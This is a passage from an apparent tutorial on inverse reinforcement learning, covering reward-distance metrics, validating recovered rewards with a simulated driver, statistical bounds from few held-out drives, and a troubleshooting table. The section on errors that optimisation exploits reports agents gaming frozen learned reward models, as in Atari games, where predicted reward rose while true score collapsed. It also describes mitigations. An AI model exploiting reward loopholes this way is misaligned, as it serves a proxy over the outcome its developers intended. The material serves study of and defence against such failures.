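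STARC's dependence on the dynamics also has a drawback. The shaped reward described earlier made the rover avoid a harmless plank because its values were computed from the old map. STARC gives that reward a distance of zero on the old map and a positive distance only once the plank is there. EPIC ignores the dynamics, so it gives a positive distance even on the old map. STARC is therefore better for a known environment, and EPIC is better for warning about problems in unknown ones.

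### When nobody knows the true reward

A real demonstrator's true reward is unknown, so an analyst can't measure how far the recovered reward is from it. They can still test the method by choosing a reward, simulating a driver who pursues it, generating as many drives as the real driver gave on the same maps, and running the whole analysis. If the analysis can't recover the chosen reward, it won't recover the real driver's. A success shows only that the software and the amount of data are adequate for a driver who behaves like the simulated one. Having the real driver play for points set by the analyst is a stronger test because it combines a known reward with human mistakes.

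Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a much larger dataset. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the recovered reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the recovered reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. This suits shared benchmarks better than a laboratory with forty recorded drives. They also suggest comparing rewards from different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. But methods that all assume the same wrong β, or lack the same feature, will agree on a wrong reward.

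An analyst who knows how the reward will be used can report Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case loss. If the use is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli's rule picks the reward that minimizes its maximum distance from the feasible rewards. The chosen reward may not itself fit the data.

### Errors that optimisation exploits

A small error in a learned reward becomes serious when a policy can collect it repeatedly. Suppose ten dry drives never enter the cell just west of the mud, and a neural network wrongly gives +0.1 for each step spent there. A rover that enters the cell and pushes against the edge of the grid for 100 steps gets a total of 9, after losing 1 on the way there, while the dry route to the goal gets −6. This reward can make the rover stay in that cell instead of driving to the goal, even if it matches the driver's behaviour perfectly.

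Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful Atari runs and trained new agents on them for 50 million steps. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents exploited loopholes in the reward models, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. Frozen models did not do significantly better than models that kept learning in any of the nine games. The models learned from comparisons, some of which were generated from demonstrations, so this was not pure IRL. But an IRL reward is normally frozen too, because the demonstrators are no longer available.

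Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation when the comparisons continued during training, because new comparisons could mark the loophole behaviour as bad. A small laboratory can do something similar by training for a while, showing the driver the result, and adding comparisons or demonstrations wherever the policy behaves strangely.

Averaging several reward models can also help. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a two-room grid where the original policies rarely visited one room. A single network often gave false high rewards in that room, and many new policies trained on its rewards did much worse than the originals. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, since five networks seldom make the same large error. Averaging hardly changed the original policies, so the benefit appeared only after retraining. The evidence comes from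 one small grid, and averaging can't remove an error that all five networks share.

### What five held-out drives can show

Suppose the robot chooses an acceptable route in all five held-out situations. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is *p*⁵, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.55. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is therefore 55%. Ten successes in ten situations raise the bound to 74%, but nine successes in ten raise it to just 61%. Showing a success rate above 90% at the same confidence level takes 29 successes with no failures.

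Running the policy a thousand times in the simulator measures how reliably it carries out its plan, not whether the driver would approve of that plan. Reusing the same five situations to test several rewards makes a pass even weaker evidence. A reward with a 55% success rate in each situation passes all five 5% of the time, but if an analyst tries ten such rewards with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

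Matching the driver's choice on every drive is also too strict a definition of success. A driver who takes the dry route 75% of the time will take it on all five drives only 24% of the time, so even the correct reward would usually fail. With so few drives, it is more realistic to test between specific rewards, as with the five drives on the 6-step map, and to report the bound on the success rate separately.

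### Finding the fault

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High score on held-out rows, poor score on held-out drives | Rows from one decision on both sides of the split | Split by drive and fit again |
| Good fit to training drives, poor predictions on the same map | Too many features for the data | Remove features or use a stronger prior |
| Fit improves when actions shift by a step | Timing error in the log | Replay the recordings from saved states |
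| Good predictions for one driver, poor ones for another | Different preferences, skill or knowledge | Fit each driver separately and ask them |
| Good predictions on the old map, poor ones on a new map | Step cost and mud not separated, wrong β, or a missing feature | Record drives on the new map and fit both maps together |
| New policy earns less learned reward than the demonstrations | Failed policy training | Fix the training before changing the reward |
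| Original policy works, new policy fails | Reward accurate only near the original policy's behaviour | Average several reward models, or use a method that plans fully for each reward |
| Learned reward rises while behaviour gets worse | Errors in rarely visited states | Find those states and add comparisons or demonstrations there |
| Robot never finishes, or ends the attempt as soon as it can | Wrong constant in the reward, with attempts of varying length | Give all attempts the same length and fit again |
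| Several rewards fit equally well but plan different routes | Ambiguity in the data | Compute the worst-case loss and record drives where the rewards disagree |
| Every other test passes, but the demonstrator objects | An option they overlooked, effort caused by the device, or an unlisted feature | Ask why, let them try every route, and record again |
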